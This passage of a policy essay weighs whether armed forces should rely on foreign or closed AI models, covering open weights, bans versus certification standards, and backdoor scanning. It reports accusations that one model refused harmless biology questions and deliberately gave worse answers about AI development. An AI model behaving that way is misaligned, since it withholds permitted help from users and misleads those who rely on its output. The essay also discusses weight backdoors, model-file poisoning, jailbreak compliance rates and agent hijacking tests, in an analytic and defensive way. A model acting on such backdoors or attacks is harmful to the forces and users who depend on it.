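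A supplier may also deliver a model that works reliably and has no backdoor but follows rules the buyer wouldn't accept. The Pentagon complained that Claude's maker imposed too many limits. A European ministry could find too few limits in a model built for a customer that demands "any lawful use", since what is lawful for American forces may not be lawful for its own. The ministry could partly address this problem by keeping its own rules outside the model, as Wei and Shu propose.

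The position depends on two beliefs. The first is that American and European interests or rules could diverge enough to make American models unusable. The shutdown of June 2026 supports this, though the order wasn't aimed at allies and lasted only 19 days. The second is that Europe can build models good enough to replace American ones. The evidence for this is weaker, because Europe has a small share of the world's AI computing power and relies on American chips.

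GLOBSEC US Foundation's *AI and allied defence* argues that the greatest risk is "unmanaged decoupling", in which NATO and the European Union develop data systems, tests and rules that don't fit together and so undermine the allies' readiness in a crisis. A European model that can't exchange information with American aircraft could be a liability in the war NATO plans for. This is a strong argument against Europe refusing American models altogether, but a weaker one against ICDS's wording, which asks that allies be *able* to manage without the United States. Forces would meet that demand if they kept a European model ready and tested it against NATO's common formats, while still using the American one daily.

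### The danger of moving too slowly

The opposite view is that falling behind is a greater danger to a state than relying on a foreign supplier. City AM summarised the British version in the headline "Adopt AI or lose future wars". The Pentagon expressed the same concern about falling behind in its January 2026 strategy. Chatham House accepts that fully home-grown AI might be preferable for Britain's national security, but calls developing it "not realistic in economic or practical terms".

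*AI in Military and Defence* (2026), by the British parliamentary group APPG AI, treats speed as a way to protect sovereignty. It says that Britain already has the innovation and that the question is whether the country can "industrialise that innovation fast enough" to protect its sovereignty, its alliances and the credibility of its deterrent. On this view, a country with its own AI model but a weak army isn't very sovereign.

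Greater capability can justify choosing a foreign model only if the difference between the available models changes military results. In cyber defence it probably does. The House chairmen cite public reports that an attacker used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model to breach several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October 2026. South Korea's government had restricted DeepSeek on its own computers 19 months earlier. Keeping a model off official machines protects the data on them, but it doesn't stop an attacker from using that model, and the defender still needs tools that can keep up.

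Other British evidence makes a stronger case for faster adoption than for a better model. City AM reports that nearly nine in ten firms had experienced delays or cuts in funding, and that techUK warned of "measurable, immediate harm" to defence firms. techUK represents technology companies, so it has an interest in more spending. But if the firms are right, late contracts are holding British forces back, and a ministry could speed up contracts whichever model it chose.

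Those who put a model's origin first can reply that a stronger model is worth nothing while it is unavailable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the stronger model is worth 100 when it works, the trusted one is worth 80 and is always available, and losing the stronger model leaves the force with nothing. The stronger model is then the better choice only if the chance of losing it is below 20 per cent. In the earlier example of a model hosted by an ally, that chance was 5 per cent in a war against a common enemy and 31 per cent in a war against a neighbour the ally supports, so the stronger model would be the better choice only in the first war.

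The result changes if the force can return to the trusted model whenever it loses the stronger one. The expected benefit in the second war is then 0.69 × 100 + 0.31 × 80, or about 94, which is better than using the trusted model alone if running both costs less than 14. The calculation leaves out tampering and the disruption of switching in wartime, but it explains why Britain could consider it unrealistic to build frontier AI at home and still pay for a more modest British model.

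### Possession of the weights

In *There's a strategic risk hidden inside closed AI systems*, James Marks (2026) is most concerned with who holds the model. Marks is a retired major general who commanded the US Army Intelligence Center and now comments on security for CNN. Fortune published the essay in July, and his biography there mentions no commercial interest in AI. He writes that no commander would accept "single point-of-failure dependence" in a weapon or a communications network, and that suppliers of closed models can change their algorithms, rewrite their policies or restrict access overnight.

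Marks uses Anthropic as his example, citing reports that its Fable 5 model refused harmless questions about biology, including basic ones about mitochondria, and accusations that it gave deliberately worse answers about advanced AI development. He concludes that a private company was shaping access to knowledge in its own interest. He thinks open-weight models give armed forces "genuine operational control" because the forces can run the models on their own machines, inspect them and adapt them to the mission.

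Marks thinks nationality matters. He wants the United States to fast-track open-weight models "built on democratic values", partly so that China doesn't become the default supplier. His argument is easier to apply to a dependent state, which has no leading company of its own to trust and might use the argument to justify choosing a Chinese model.

These choices all rest on the belief that having the weights gives a force real control over what the model does. There is good evidence that having them protects supply, because nobody could have switched off a stored copy in June 2026. But inspecting them can't reveal everything the model will do, because no scanner can rule out every backdoor.

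An opponent can also point out that a ministry can run a closed model on its own machines, as Anthropic says was the case with its models at the Pentagon. If suppliers agree to this, the ministry can use the stronger closed model and avoid most of the dangers Marks describes. But it still has to negotiate for the next version, and a small state may not get the terms the Pentagon got.

### Standards instead of bans

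Fedasiuk, who works on China and technology at the American Enterprise Institute and previously advised the State Department, takes the spread of Chinese models seriously. He reports that their share of the world's AI workloads rose from 1 per cent in late 2024 to 30 per cent by the end of 2025. But he thinks a general ban would be "unenforceable in practice". Anyone can download DeepSeek or Qwen from dozens of sites, and requests to hosted versions can pass through intermediaries. A broad ban would also catch thousands of models adapted by developers with no link to Chinese intelligence.

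He proposes several rules instead. The Commerce Department would require sites such as Hugging Face to document where models come from and scan them for known signs of poisoning. The government's standards institute could offer a certificate for model weights, like the safety marks on electrical goods. Companies would have to disclose where they process users' data, and American cloud providers would be allowed to offer only models that pass minimum safety tests.

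Fedasiuk does want to bar federal contractors from using any model that processes data on servers located in, or accessible from, an adversary's country. A contractor could therefore run Qwen on an isolated American machine but couldn't send requests to Alibaba's servers in China. This rule fits the evidence on exposure well, because each request to DeepSeek's V3 could carry up to 100,000 words of a user's code and earlier conversation, whereas a copy on an isolated machine sends nothing. Section 1532, by contrast, bans DeepSeek's model whether it runs on the company's servers or on an isolated machine.

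Standards are a good substitute for bans only if tests can tell safe models from dangerous ones. Fedasiuk concedes that "no certification can guarantee the absence of a backdoor" in even a mid-sized model. He hopes standards will deter casual attackers and make somebody legally responsible when a serious attack succeeds. That is a reasonable goal for the whole economy, but a defence ministry worries mainly about foreign intelligence services, which his standards are least likely to stop.

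Some of his evidence also concerns program code in model files rather than backdoors in the weights. He cites the security company Protect AI, which had found 352,000 suspicious files across 51,700 models on Hugging Face by April 2025. Such files usually contain ordinary program code that could run when someone opens the model. Scanners can look for that code directly, and requiring a scan would probably help a lot, but a backdoor in the weights leaves no such code to find.

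The safety tests Fedasiuk suggests would measure the wrong thing for an armed force. They test for jailbreaking, in which a user words a harmful request to get around the model's safety training. In one government evaluation, DeepSeek's R1 model complied with 94 per cent of such requests, compared with 8 per cent for leading American models. Fedasiuk expects that requiring a minimum score would exclude many Chinese models. A high score only shows that a model resists its own user. The model could still contain a backdoor, and a military cyber unit often needs a model that helps with work that looks malicious. CAISI's tests of agent hijacking, in which the attacker is an outsider, would make a better military standard.

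The House chairmen's history of Huawei and DJI is the best argument against waiting for such standards. If officials need three years to agree on a test, contractors may have built Chinese models into hundreds of products by then. A ban is also easiest to enforce in defence, because the ministry controls its own networks and can penalise a contractor that breaks its contract. But officials first have to find out what a product contains, and the defence act's ban gives a contractor another reason to hide a Chinese base model.

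US law already takes both approaches for the armed forces. Section 1513 of the act that bans DeepSeek orders security standards for the defence department's AI, and Lawfare notes that these will become requirements in all relevant procurement contracts. The standards could cover a Kimi model or an American one outside the ban. If they require contractors to name the base model and prove it, they would also make the ban much harder to evade.
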